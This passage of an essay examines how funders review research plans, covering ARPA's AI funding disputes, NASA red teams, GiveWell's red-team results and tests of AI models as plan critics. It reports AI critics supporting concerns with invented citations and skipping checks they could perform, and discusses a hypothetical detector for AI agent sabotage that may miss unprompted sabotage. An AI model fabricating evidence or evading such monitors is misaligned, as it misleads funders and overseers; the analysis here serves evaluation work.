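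The section listed nine milestones dated between September 1975 and September 1976. The group also promised eight pieces of software, most of them without dates because it had not decided the order. One possible project was to check Gödel's proof about the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. To explain the project's value to ARPA, the group argued that representing reasoning was equally difficult in many subjects, so the choice of problem was mainly a matter of taste. It added that it might never finish the project, because it might learn all it needed along the way. This answer was probably honest, but it was a poor one to give a director who was looking for a buyer.

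In late August, ARPA's computing office told McCarthy that he had asked for considerably more money than the agency had. Headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on tangible defence problems. The office liked the changes to the computer vision section. By October the laboratory expected its total funding to stay about the same for eighteen months.

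A much larger cut followed. In March 1977, McCarthy (1977) protested that ARPA's revised budget gave $200,000 to basic AI, formal reasoning and the mathematical theory of computation, about 35% of the $566,000 he had requested. He offered to start the full programme if ARPA paid $300,000, and to seek the rest elsewhere, mainly from the National Science Foundation. Without the extra $100,000, he would have to reduce the work in July.

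### Was ARPA right to ask?

A defence agency has good reason to ask what its research is for, especially after spending ten years and $50 million on it. Licklider conceded that his office had always been weak at dealing with the parts of the department that might use its results. He did not want a fight, and ended the Easter Message by proposing to add a large engineering and applications wing to the research community.

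ARPA's demand for a roadmap also brought out criticism that the laboratories might otherwise have kept to themselves. Their replies survive in *A Look up the Road to AI* (1975), a file that opens with a note from Les Earnest at Stanford. In one reply, Patrick Winston of MIT complained that some recent theses illustrated an idea on a single simple problem that any method could have solved. He also thought that researchers with ten problems to solve tended to put their resources into the easiest and neglect the hard ones. Either habit could hide a fatal flaw, and knowing about them would help a reviewer find it.

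Heilmeier's questions left room for bold ideas. He told DARPA that his proudest moment was the first flight of Have Blue, the first stealth aircraft. Its designers broke a basic rule of aircraft design by giving up aerodynamic performance to make it hard to detect by radar. But the value of success was obvious because enemy missiles were shooting aircraft down. Heilmeier chose this example himself, though, and Have Blue was an engineering project based on a principle its designers already understood, whereas formal reasoning in 1975 had no equivalent principle.

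McCarthy's main objection was that ARPA would get the plans it asked for, but the results of basic research would match them less closely than in applied work. He pointed out that a plan can allow only for difficulties already identified, so progress would be slower than expected, and scaling down the promises would not fix this. Earnest similarly told Telepolis that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". McCarthy thought ARPA could reasonably ask for useful results along the way, but if it paid for nothing else, the field would run out of new ideas.

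Earnest notes in *A Look up the Road to AI* that people usually describe their needs in terms of the technology they have, so a funder that starts by asking users what they need will miss what new technology could make possible. Offers of money also can't show demand from buyers who don't yet exist.

In a message of 7 March 1975, McCarthy compared AI funding to insurance. He wrote that a sudden breakthrough in AI could matter as much to the military as nuclear fission had, and that by supporting the field, ARPA had made it more than 90% likely that any such breakthrough would have happened in an American laboratory it funded. He argued that maximising the chance of a breakthrough is not quite the same as perfecting the details of a research plan.

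The insurance argument justifies spending something on AI, but it doesn't help an official decide how much to spend or which of two proposals to fund. No single year's results can prove it wrong, because the absence of a breakthrough can equally be taken as a reason to keep paying. McCarthy said he was not asking for unconditional support, but an official who accepted his argument would still have needed something like Heilmeier's questions to choose between laboratories.

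Formal reasoning now looks like an excellent bet. In 2026, computers can check proofs of major mathematical theorems and of security properties of real software, and AI systems can write such proofs. McCarthy's group was right that the technique was promising, and Earnest's prediction that formal proof would replace debugging has begun to come true.

ARPA may still have been right by its own aims. Heilmeier wanted technology that could help "now, not 20 years from now", and this took about fifty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit 51 years away has to be about twelve times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same. ARPA also wanted basic research to continue, with another agency paying for it. It is unclear whether the 1977 cut delayed anything, since later proof checkers did not necessarily depend on FOL and needed far more computing power than anyone had then.

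The dispute is hard to score as either a hit or a false stop because whether a flaw is fatal depends on the project's aim, and the two sides had different aims. ARPA had found a real flaw in the plan's relevance if the aim was to solve a military problem within a few years, but no flaw if the aim was to learn how machines could represent reasoning. A funder and a research team could avoid much of this kind of dispute by agreeing on the aim, and on when results are due, before anyone criticizes the plan.

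### A speech programme without an agreed exam

ARPA's speech-understanding programme shows what happens when nobody settles the final "exam" at the start. Lawrence Roberts, then head of the computing office, began it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council, he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words from any speaker. His own advisory board, which included Licklider, reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow.

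The advisory board had probably fixed a feasibility problem before most of the money was spent. But neither the board nor anyone else had fully worked out how to test the finished systems. Five years later, HARPY came closest of these systems to the original goals and may have exceeded them. Researchers and ARPA officials argued about how the tests had been run, some officials concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the second project. Telepolis sides with the researchers and states that the programme had met its milestones.

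Stopping may have been a mistake, since a leading dictation program of the late 1990s, from Dragon Systems, grew directly out of work in the ARPA programme. But the timing partly supports the agency's decision. When Dragon's founders moved to IBM after 1975, their program there needed about an hour of computing to decode one spoken sentence, and they could not sell dictation software for natural speech until desktop computers were much faster. A second project in 1976 would also have been limited by slow computers, though it might have improved the methods in the meantime.

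When DARPA resumed large-scale research on speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. Annual evaluations then helped the best techniques spread quickly. Critics thought the evaluations also narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried, which is a drawback of any shared test.

### The thin record of murder boards

There seems to be no full public account of a murder board on a research plan that covers the plan, the flaw, the decision and the result. Writers on murder boards explain how to run one or where the name came from, and the best-known examples are rehearsals for nominees. Boards meet in private, and an organisation that cancels a plan has no reason to publish the plan's weaknesses.

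One reported case from ARPA is a partial example. M. Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research and supported Licklider's programmes, recalled in Telepolis that Heilmeier asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advise the Defense Department, to examine the whole field of AI. Denicoff said the politics were "as bloody as they could ever be", and that Heilmeier had wanted to eliminate AI research but settled for ending the speech programme. The review was hostile and had a clear outcome, but Denicoff was on the losing side and does not explain what the Jasons found. It also examined a field that ARPA had funded for years rather than a new plan.

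The proposal that launched AI as a field is a better example of reviewers doubting a plan before funding it. In 1955, McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer seminar at Dartmouth. Two foundation officials, Warren Weaver and Robert Morison, were sceptical. According to the National Research Council, Morison pushed McCarthy and his colleague Claude Shannon to invite a wider range of people and made other suggestions, many of which they adopted. Morison still had doubts about the revised proposal, but the foundation gave them $7,500.

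Morison was a single official asking for changes, not a murder board, but he did much of what a good board should do. His criticism improved the plan, and the foundation risked so little that a failure would have done it little harm. A board that could only approve or reject the plan might well have rejected it, since the proposal's central conjecture was that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

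### NASA's red teams and the Genesis capsule

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999. The Mars Climate Orbiter disappeared in September because one ground program supplied figures in imperial units and another expected metric. The Mars Polar Lander was already on its way, so the board that investigated the orbiter also looked for risks to the lander. The lander disappeared in December. A later review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from the landing legs, which made the software shut down the engines while the lander was still well above the ground.

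The reviewers had ten weeks between the two losses. By then NASA had spent most of the money and could no longer change the hardware, but engineers could still have changed the software from Earth if someone had found the error.

NASA then assigned red teams of experienced engineers to other missions before launch, to look for mistakes that the projects' own reviews had missed. One team reviewed Genesis, a mission to collect particles from the solar wind, after NASA had already paid for the spacecraft and largely built it. The team could still have prevented a failure, but its job was very different from deciding whether to fund a plan.

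In September 2004 the Genesis capsule returned to Earth, failed to open its parachutes and hit the Utah desert at about 300 kilometres an hour. Gravity switches should have sensed the capsule slowing in the atmosphere and started the parachute sequence. The design had them the wrong way round, so they never triggered.

NASA's Genesis Mishap Investigation Board traced the crash to four failures in a row. The designers reversed the switches, the design reviews didn't catch the error, the checks on the finished design didn't catch it either, and the red team didn't notice that those checks had failed. The board thought technical reviews in general had become too superficial. Its chair, Michael Ryschkewitsch, said engineers had also skipped a pre-launch test that could easily have exposed the mistake.

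The layers of checking at Genesis were not independent. The board blamed unfounded confidence in designs borrowed from earlier missions, and the parachute electronics drew on those of Stardust, another sample-return capsule. If each reviewer believes that a part has already been proven, each will spend their time on something else. Stardust landed safely in 2006, but it had not yet returned to Earth when Genesis was launched.

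Despite the flaw, scientists recovered enough usable material from the wreckage to achieve most of the mission's scientific goals, though this was due to luck rather than to any review.

### What the misses have in common

Lack of access to information explains only part of these failures. Heilmeier complained that he had no useful reports from the laboratories. But in the Genesis and speech programme cases, reviewers needed to look harder at information they already had. The Genesis project's own drawings showed the direction of the switches, and everyone who planned the speech programme could see that it had no complete test.

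The bigger problem was how thoroughly reviewers checked the work. The Genesis red team had to find out whether anyone had tested the direction of the switches, which takes more persistence than confirming that the project had a testing process. At DARPA, the demand for plain language made thorough checking harder. Heilmeier admitted to the agency that he did not understand some of the AI research, and he brought in people to evaluate it. A director can judge from a jargon-free proposal whether the aim is worthwhile, but as McCarthy pointed out, such a proposal can't fully explain why one method should work better than another. A funder probably needs both a plain summary and a technical appendix, each read by a different person.

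More time helps reviewers only if the plan can still be changed. The lander's reviewers had ten weeks, but the spacecraft was already in flight. The speech programme's advisers had all the time they needed in 1971 to write down the test conditions, which would have cost almost nothing. They didn't, and the omission became expensive only after the agency had spent five years of funding.

The people with authority over funding were often not the ones who knew the most about the research. Heilmeier read and signed every funding order, so his objections mattered even when he was unsure of the science. The National Academy's committee presumably knew more about speech, but Roberts could ignore its advice. Reviewers who can only advise need someone who controls the money to answer their objections in writing, or the objections may be ignored.

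A reviewer with little time could pick the assumption the whole plan depends on and ask to see the evidence for it, instead of a statement that somebody has checked it. For Genesis, that meant the result of a test on the switches. For the detector plan, it would mean opening ten of the sabotaged records and reading the agent's notes.

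## GiveWell's red team and the grants it changed

In September 2024, GiveWell published what its red team had found the year before, with a guess at how much grant money the findings would move. In December 2025, it estimated how much they had moved. Very few other funders seem to have published a record like this, so it is the best available evidence on what a grant red team achieves.

GiveWell looks for health programmes in poor countries that do the most good per dollar. According to its *Metrics Report 2024*, GiveWell directed $397 million to charities that year, including gifts donors made on its advice, and 76% of the money went to its four top charities. Two prevent malaria, one with insecticide-treated bed nets and the other with seasonal drugs for children. The third gives children vitamin A, and the fourth pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated.

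The core team of about five staff spent two weeks on each charity, or about 1,600 hours in all, which is about 3% of GiveWell's annual research. Nine outside experts also gave feedback.

### Four mistakes and ten postponed problems

The red team found no error that seriously weakened the case for any of the four charities. It found 14 smaller problems, four of which GiveWell classed as mistakes it should already have caught. The table shows what came of these four and how GiveWell rated its progress on each, where 10 means completely resolved.

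| Mistake | What changed in the research | Grants added | Grants prevented | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking disease figures from one source without checking them | New guidance on combining several sources | $34 million | $14 million | 8 |
| Underestimating how many people get nets, vaccines or vitamin A elsewhere | Estimated cost-effectiveness of bed nets fell by 20–25% | None for nets | None for nets | 7 |
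| Ignoring overlap between programmes | Estimated benefit of vitamin A fell by about 15% where children also get a preventive antibiotic | None reported | None reported | 7 |
| Consulting outside experts too rarely | About 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 in 2023 | About $1 million | About $4 million | 8 |

GiveWell already knew about the other ten problems but had put off fixing them. Some were old or inconsistent assumptions, such as how long a bed net lasts. Others were missing checks, such as comparing a charity's own count of the children it reached with national surveys. The model for bed nets had also grown to 225 lines, which made it hard for outsiders to criticise. GiveWell rated its progress on these ten problems between 4 and 8. When the United States cut foreign aid, GiveWell postponed most of its planned work on one of them, how its grants affect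 other funders.

One of the ten, that vitamin A may save far fewer lives than GiveWell assumes, could still turn out to be a fatal flaw. GiveWell relies on a pooled analysis which finds that vitamin A reduces child deaths by either 24% or 12%, depending on the statistical method. GiveWell starts with the higher figure and adjusts it downwards. The largest trial found only a small effect. Christine Benn, one of the outside experts, argued that the harms of mass campaigns cancel out the benefits and that the campaigns should not be a top priority. GiveWell set aside an unpublished analysis she had sent, partly because it covered only three places and its results were consistent with anything from 14% fewer deaths to 47% more.

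GiveWell still directed $54 million to the vitamin A charity in 2024. That may be reasonable, because an uncertain programme can be worth funding if it is cheap. But the red team could not resolve the uncertainty, and a longer review might not have either. GiveWell is considering paying for new trials, which could resolve it.

### The forecast and the result

To forecast the effect on its grants, GiveWell estimated the size of each grant that a finding might decide, the chance that the finding would reverse the decision, and the share of credit the red team would deserve. It multiplied the three, so a $20 million grant with a 30% chance of reversal and half the credit would count as $3 million. GiveWell expected to make $5 million to $40 million in grants it would not otherwise have made, and to withhold $5 million to $40 million it would otherwise have given, out of about $325 million.

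The later estimate was about $37 million in added grants and $20 million in prevented ones, out of about $340 million. Both figures are within the forecast range, but this is only weak evidence of foresight because the top of the range was eight times the bottom, and GiveWell published the forecast more than halfway through the grantmaking year it covered.

The ten problems that GiveWell had postponed affected very little money. Subtracting the four mistakes leaves only about $2 million in each direction. Staff were apparently right to give these problems a low priority, at least for the 2024 grants. The red team was most useful for finding an error that staff had overlooked.

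### Disease figures from a single source

GiveWell needs to know how many children a disease kills in a given place, because a programme that halves malaria deaths saves twice as many lives where malaria kills twice as many children. For years it took most of these figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which estimates the burden of disease worldwide. GiveWell's *Guidance on Burden* (2025) gives consistency and convenience as the reasons.

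The red team compared the IHME figures with United Nations estimates and found large gaps. In Chad, IHME estimated that 0.69% of children die of malaria before the age of five, while the UN estimated about 1.6%. GiveWell raised its own estimate by about 70%, to roughly the average of the two. It then made two grants in Chad that it probably would not have made otherwise, $25 million for bed nets and $3 million for malaria drugs. A similar correction in Cameroon led it to renew a grant of about $5 million. In the Nigerian state of Anambra, the old figures had been too high, and GiveWell decided not to renew a $20 million bed-net campaign.

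If the new figures are right, GiveWell would therefore have wrongly withheld most of the money that the red team's work redirected. A red team asked only for reasons to reject grants would have had little reason to notice that malaria in Chad was worse than GiveWell thought. GiveWell had asked its staff to look for underestimates as well as overestimates, which probably accounts for much of the exercise's measured effect. A funder that wants to find grants it is wrongly rejecting could give the same instruction at no cost.

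However, the new figures may be wrong. IHME and the UN both build their estimates largely from household surveys, so averaging them helps less than averaging two independent sources would. In the Nigerian states where the vaccination charity works, states with high child death rates in one set of estimates tended to have low rates in the other. In *Malaria Consortium* (2025), the page for a later grant in Chad, GiveWell staff wrote that they had "unusually low confidence" in the country's figures for child malaria deaths. If IHME was right about Chad, the red team led GiveWell to spend $28 million in the wrong place.

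GiveWell has since paid for better estimates of what children die of in Nigeria. It calculated in *Johns Hopkins CA CODE* that the grant would be worthwhile if it had a 10% chance of changing where $8 million a year goes. Funding better estimates may be the most useful follow-up when a red team shows that two sources disagree but cannot tell which to believe.

The $37 million also depends on how GiveWell divided the credit. The $34 million it attributes to the new disease figures is about the full value of the added grants in Chad and Cameroon, so GiveWell seems to have given red teaming nearly all the credit for them. If the red team deserved only half the credit because someone would have noticed the problem anyway, the total for added grants would fall to about $20 million.

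### Bed nets from other sources

A free bed net does no good if the family would have had one anyway. GiveWell had assumed that 5% to 10% of people would get nets without a mass campaign, because that was the share in the comparison groups of trials from the 1980s and 1990s. But clinics in many countries now give nets to pregnant women and young children. After the red team raised the issue, GiveWell used survey data to estimate that, without a campaign, 23% of children under five would sleep under a net in Nigeria, 28% in Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and 29% in Zambia.

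If a campaign reaches every child and 5% would have had a net anyway, it protects 95 extra children in every hundred. If 28% would have had one, it protects 72, or 24% fewer for the same money. GiveWell's own estimates of cost-effectiveness fell by 20% to 25%.

This correction did not change any grants, because a funder with a fixed bar only changes its decisions about programmes close to that bar. GiveWell's bar for the Cameroon grant was eight times its benchmark. A campaign rated at 16 times the benchmark drops to 12 after a 25% cut and still gets funded. Only those rated between 8 and about 10.7 would fall below the bar. GiveWell has rated the bed-net campaigns it supports at between 9 and 23 times the benchmark (*Malaria Consortium*, 2026), so most of them would stay above the bar after the cut.

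Some corrections also offset each other. In Chad, 70% more malaria deaths would make nets about 70% more valuable, but the nets families already had would reduce this gain to roughly 30%. If the red team had found only one of these errors, GiveWell's estimate might have been less accurate than if it had found both.

The same criticism turned out to be wrong about vaccines. The red team noticed that vaccination rates in several Nigerian states had been rising quickly before the charity arrived, which suggested that GiveWell was overestimating the programme's cost-effectiveness by about 10%. When staff checked newer surveys, they found that rates had risen more slowly or fallen, and they raised their estimate by 8% to 20%. The objection was reasonable given the evidence available, but the red team would have done harm if GiveWell had cut the programme's funding because of it. GiveWell avoided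 this by investigating the objection first.

### The review of iron programmes

GiveWell ran a smaller exercise in June and July 2024 on its grants for iron supplements and iron-fortified food, which reduce anaemia. Four staff worked on it for one week, with feedback from three outside experts (*What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking*, 2025). This time the experts gave their views while the staff were still working, so the team could ask them questions.

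The team listed five issues, and the first two resembled problems with the top charities. First, GiveWell had relied on a 2013 analysis in which iron supplements cut anaemia by 50%, but a 2023 analysis put the figure at 39%. The newer analysis also showed signs of publication bias, which the first red team had missed in the vitamin A research. Correcting for this bias shrank the effect on some blood measures by 60% to 80%. The second issue was whether 60% to 70% of young children in India really have anaemia. One expert pointed out that surveyors who squeeze a child's finger too hard may get a diluted drop of blood, which would inflate the estimate.

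The other three issues were how much anaemia harms people's lives, whether GiveWell was missing good opportunities in sub-Saharan Africa, and whether it should collect new data instead of refining its guesses. In January 2025 GiveWell recommended $3.8 million for a trial in Bangladesh to collect the kind of evidence the red team had wanted, on how much mild, moderate and severe anaemia affect women's health and work (GiveWell's *Walter and Eliza Hall Institute of Medical Research*).

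GiveWell guessed, without modelling the figures, that the iron review would add $1 million to $10 million in grants a year for five years and prevent a similar amount. It planned to report on the issues in 2026. It also admitted that it had chosen the three experts for their knowledge of iron programmes and had not looked for sceptics. None of them found a fundamental problem, but people who have built careers on iron programmes may be unlikely to find one.

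### Did the changes do any good?

GiveWell moved the money because its estimates changed, then used the same estimates to judge that the move was right. That judgment doesn't show that the changed grant was better. Showing an improvement would require comparing the lives saved in Chad with the lives the same money would have saved elsewhere.

GiveWell compares what it expected from some completed grants with what happened. It had rated a 2021 vitamin A grant in Nigeria as 24 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. It later lowered the figure to between 3 and 11 times, depending on the state, partly because more children were getting vitamin A through routine health services. This supports the red team's concern about other sources. The revision also shows that GiveWell's estimates can be wrong by much more than the 15% to 25% by which the red team's findings usually changed them.

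Even so, the exercise was probably worth its cost. If a week of a researcher's time costs $8,000, the core team's work cost about $320,000. To cover that, the $37 million in added grants would have to do only about 1% more good than the grants they replaced. The follow-up work took far longer, but even if it cost ten times as much, a 10% improvement would be enough.

The red team's ability to find fatal flaws is much less clear. The team found none in four programmes, which could mean that there were none or that it missed them. GiveWell could learn more by planting a few serious errors in a copy of one of its models and asking a new team to review it.

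GiveWell's critics also had an easier job than reviewers of a new research plan would have. The charities had been working for years, so the critics could examine surveys, costs and coverage figures. The decision was easier too, since GiveWell only had to adjust its next round of grants, not cancel a newly proposed project.

Critics can also check the hundreds of numbers in a cost-effectiveness model. In one model for Uganda, the red team found that GiveWell had included the cost of an extra round of malaria drugs but not the benefit, which made the programme look about 15% less cost-effective than it was. One of the iron experts noticed that GiveWell expected fortified food to reduce anaemia by 25% in large programmes, although trials had found only 22%. Reviewers can catch errors like these without knowing whether the programme works.

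Few such checks are possible for an open research question. For example, nobody can look up how often instructed sabotage resembles unprompted sabotage. A funder could still ask the detector team to write a 15-line model of the project's value, like the short versions GiveWell now publishes alongside its long ones. One line would have to give the share of unprompted sabotage that the detector will catch, with a source. A reviewer could see within minutes that the team had no source for that figure.

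GiveWell approved 131 grants in its 2025 grantmaking year, far too many to give each one a full red team, so it has also begun testing AI models as critics.

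## AI systems as critics of research plans

GiveWell's human red team took about ten person-weeks per charity, while an AI model can criticise a research plan in minutes. A good critic has to list objections, rank them by importance and, ideally, predict whether the plan will fail. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others, so a high score for listing objections doesn't show that it can identify the one that would make the plan fail.

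### GiveWell's trial

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell had AI models criticise its research on six kinds of health programme. It tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful.

For each programme, staff had ChatGPT 5 Pro search the academic literature and write a summary of 15 to 20 pages. They gave the critic this summary along with GiveWell's published report and internal documents, such as notes of calls with experts. They prompted it to list 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering them, then check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each would change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. Researchers who knew the programme then sorted the results. The setup took about 15 minutes and the sorting about an hour.

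| Programme | Critiques | Worth pursuing | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | Three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell judged about 15% of the critiques useful. Staff spent 75 minutes per programme, or roughly 26 minutes for each critique worth pursuing and 75 minutes for each new one. One very good new critique was that malnutrition programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their thinnest, and again on discharge, and some of the children would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the benefit.

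Staff already knew about the other 11 problems but had left them out of the documents they gave the models. This is a little like a test with planted errors, and it shows that the models can find real problems. The hit rate is unknown because GiveWell did not count the known problems that the models missed.

The models supported some reasonable concerns with invented evidence. One suggested that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. GiveWell could not find any such focus groups, but it still plans to investigate the concern. A funder that rejected every critique with a false citation would have missed it. The models also gave precise figures for the effect of a problem, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, with no real basis.

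The models were most helpful on topics GiveWell had read little about. They found studies on syphilis that its staff had not seen, but added little on bed nets. In a forum discussion of the trial, a commenter asked whether researchers would have learned more by spending the time reading the literature themselves. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell replied that it had not rigorously compared the two approaches.

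By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%. Phillips expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. The time required is certainly low enough, since one person spending 75 minutes per grant could review a full year of GiveWell's grants in about four weeks.

### Attempts to improve the method

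GiveWell has since built a system in which several AI agents criticise its work from different points of view and others check the quality of the critiques. Phillips reports that this system performs better than the 2025 method but gives no figures.

An outsider also tried to improve on the trial and described the result in a forum post, *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*. In this version, one agent splits the research into narrow questions, and others investigate them with notes on what GiveWell has already taken into account. A separate agent checks every factual claim, another tests each critique's effect on GiveWell's spreadsheet, and two more argue over whether the critique holds up. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 critiques survived with no invented citations, and the run cost about $30.

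The post compares this 90% with GiveWell's 15–30%, but the two figures measure different things. GiveWell's staff judged the critiques in its trial, whereas the new system judged its own, and its author concedes that the filters may be too lenient. The author also used Claude, while GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT, so any improvement could come partly from the model. GiveWell's staff could compare the two systems directly by rating both sets of critiques without knowing which system wrote them.

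### Listing objections

Tests with planted errors measure more precisely how many flaws AI models find. In late 2025, *FLAWS* reported that GPT-5, allowed ten guesses per paper, located 39% of 713 planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 357 errors planted in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. They tried both a one-sentence request for a referee's report and a 978-line prompt of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of errors each model found.

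| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The best of these results are well above the quarter to a third of serious errors that human journal reviewers found in earlier tests, though those tests used different papers and errors. The choice of model matters a lot, and for the weaker models, so does the prompt. A funder that picked Gemini 3.1 Pro and simply asked for a review would have missed nearly nine errors in ten.

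Zubeldia and colleagues also found that a model may skip a check it is able to make. One version of Claude could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but never did. The team's own system, Skepthical, is required to read them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature.

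Different models find different errors. In Litvak's test on psychology papers in June 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper. Pooling all the general-purpose models raised the total to 91, whereas running the same model three times caught no more. But the pooled models made more than 3,000 comments on ten papers, and someone has to sort through them, though many were presumably duplicates.

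Research proposals may be harder for AI systems to review than papers. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, made 42 kinds of damaging change to six real British proposals or to the funding calls they answered. Their AI reviewer noticed only 21% of the changes. It did best when the proposal no longer fitted the call (41%) and worst when the writing had become unclear (6%). By their counts, it fully identified about 21% of the flaws in the timeline and 8% of those in the team's competence, though either kind of flaw could easily make a project fail.

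These low figures are partly due to the model, GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Thorne and colleagues kept the proposals on isolated machines for confidentiality, and a funder with the same rule may have to use a weaker model. Having the model play five experts, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, worked no better than a single reading, as one would expect if all five miss the same flaws.

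Reviewing groups of related sections separately raised the detection score from 17% to 29%. This method could make it harder to find a flaw like the one in the sabotage detector plan, which appears only when someone compares the aim with the final test. A funder could add a step that gives the model only those two parts and asks whether passing the test would show that the project had met its aim.

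### Ranking objections by importance

GiveWell asked the models to keep only their best critiques but found the models unhelpful for filtering their own results. Ebadian and colleagues measured this weakness on machine-learning experiments in October 2026. They turned published experiments into proposals of about 1,050 words, then copied each proposal and changed around 2% of the copy's text to introduce one flaw. Models had to say which version was sounder, and got credit only if they chose correctly with the versions shown in both orders.

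Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. In a separate test, it scored each version on its own, as a funder's reviewer would have to. It gave the sound version the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that an earlier group of models found easy, so Opus 5 would probably do better on an ordinary mix of pairs.

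When models chose the flawed version, they had often named the flaw but then dismissed it as standard practice, accepted the proposal's own justification, or mistook detail for rigour. A model could easily make all of these mistakes with the detector plan, because it has exact targets, 2,000 unseen test records, and a design that most machine-learning researchers would consider normal. A model might well mention that the agents were acting under orders, but list this eighth out of fifteen objections, below the cost of computing.

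Models seem to review plans better when their instructions are more adversarial. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on 896 difficult pairs when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one version contained a flaw, and better still when they also named the type of flaw. But every pair contained a flawed version, so the test can't show how often the same instruction would make a model invent a fatal flaw in a sound plan.

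Some AI researchers have written prompts that resemble a premortem. *PreFlect* (2026) has an AI agent check its plan before acting and flag at most two errors that would cause failure, which forces it to rank them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model imagines that a consensus forecast turned out badly wrong and explains why. Both prompts were written for other tasks, and there seems to be no published test of an AI-run premortem on research plans.

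Unlike Klein's method, an AI premortem also couldn't draw on what team members have kept to themselves. The detector team's engineer would have to mention the four-month wait before an AI critic could take it into account. A private chat with a model might make that easy, though the engineer would need to trust that notes from the chat stayed private.

### Predicting which ideas will work

The best evidence on how far early ratings can mislead comes from people's judgements of AI-written ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea about how to prompt language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The table compares the reviewers'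 scores, out of 10, with the scores experts gave the same ideas before they were carried out.

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but their scores fell significantly more afterwards. They ended up slightly below the human ideas, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The correlation between an idea's early and later scores was mostly weak. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often assumed the method would work and paid little attention to the design of the experiments. Afterwards they noticed missing comparisons and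 high computing requirements, some of which a careful reviewer could have found in the plan.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether AI can predict results directly. Given two ideas from a published paper, a model had to pick the one that had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Models available at the time, including o3, did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The trained model picked correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

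On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system scored 64.4%, while the majority view of five experts scored 48.9%. This is modest evidence that the system beats people, because the difference is seven pairs and each expert spent only about nine minutes per pair. The system also correctly predicted whether unpublished ideas would beat a standard method in 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

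In a similar test, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found that GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training, while a much smaller model trained on past results scored 77.1%. Records of past results also help once work is under way. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had models forecast, after 20% of the computing budget had been used, how a language model's training would turn out. Giving a leading model a database of 1,726 earlier runs cut its error by 39%. A funder that wants useful predictions should therefore keep good records of its projects, including the failures.

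A model's own research may add little to its judgment of a plan. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models proposed small experiments, forecast their results and ranked the experiments, and another AI system then tried to run every one. The models' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts or rankings over those they made from only the original paper and the experiment descriptions.

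Even a perfect forecast of test results could miss a fatal flaw. An excellent forecaster would correctly predict that the sabotage detector would reach 95% on its test records. To find the flaw, the funder would have to ask how the detector would perform on sabotage that nobody ordered, and past benchmark results provide little evidence about that.

### False alarms

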